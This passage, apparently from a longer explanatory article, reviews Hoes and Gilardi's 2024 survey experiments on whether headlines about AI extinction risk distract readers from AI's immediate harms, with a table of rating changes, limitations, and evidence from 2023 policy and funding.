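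They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

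Participants then rated whether AI is capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A low p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation, and the adjusted values are corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
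|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
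| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Most of the ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or hardly changed, when they should have fallen if the headlines had also distracted people from those harms. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

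The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It would fit the distraction charge, since it would mean that people treated present harms as less important after reading about extinction. The fall did not recur in the larger June study. Judging by its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, that study has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which makes a fall of more than 0.2 points unlikely. The two results have a simple average of about a 0.15-point fall on a ten-point scale, which would matter little even if it were real.

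Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they find no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which fits these results better than the flat denial in their title. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, taking the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

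The participants read a handful of headlines and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage do. The first experiment also took place four weeks after newspapers had reported the survey. Some people in the control group had probably seen extinction headlines already, which would make any effect look smaller. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could give both extinction and discrimination a 9, whereas an editor with limited space on the front page has to choose between them.

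### Editors, funders and regulators

Critics who worry about what gets funded and regulated can therefore accept these results and keep their objection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, counts the experiments as evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

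Events in 2023, when extinction warnings first became common in the news, are mixed evidence on whether those warnings distracted from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the international AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness.

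Funding for work on present harms continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the League was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. The League might have received even more if fewer people had been talking about extinction, but a critic who believes this needs evidence.

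In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on existential risk have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the threat to their own lives. If they are right, campaigners against extinction risk have a practical reason to talk about the harms that van Erven wants people to notice.
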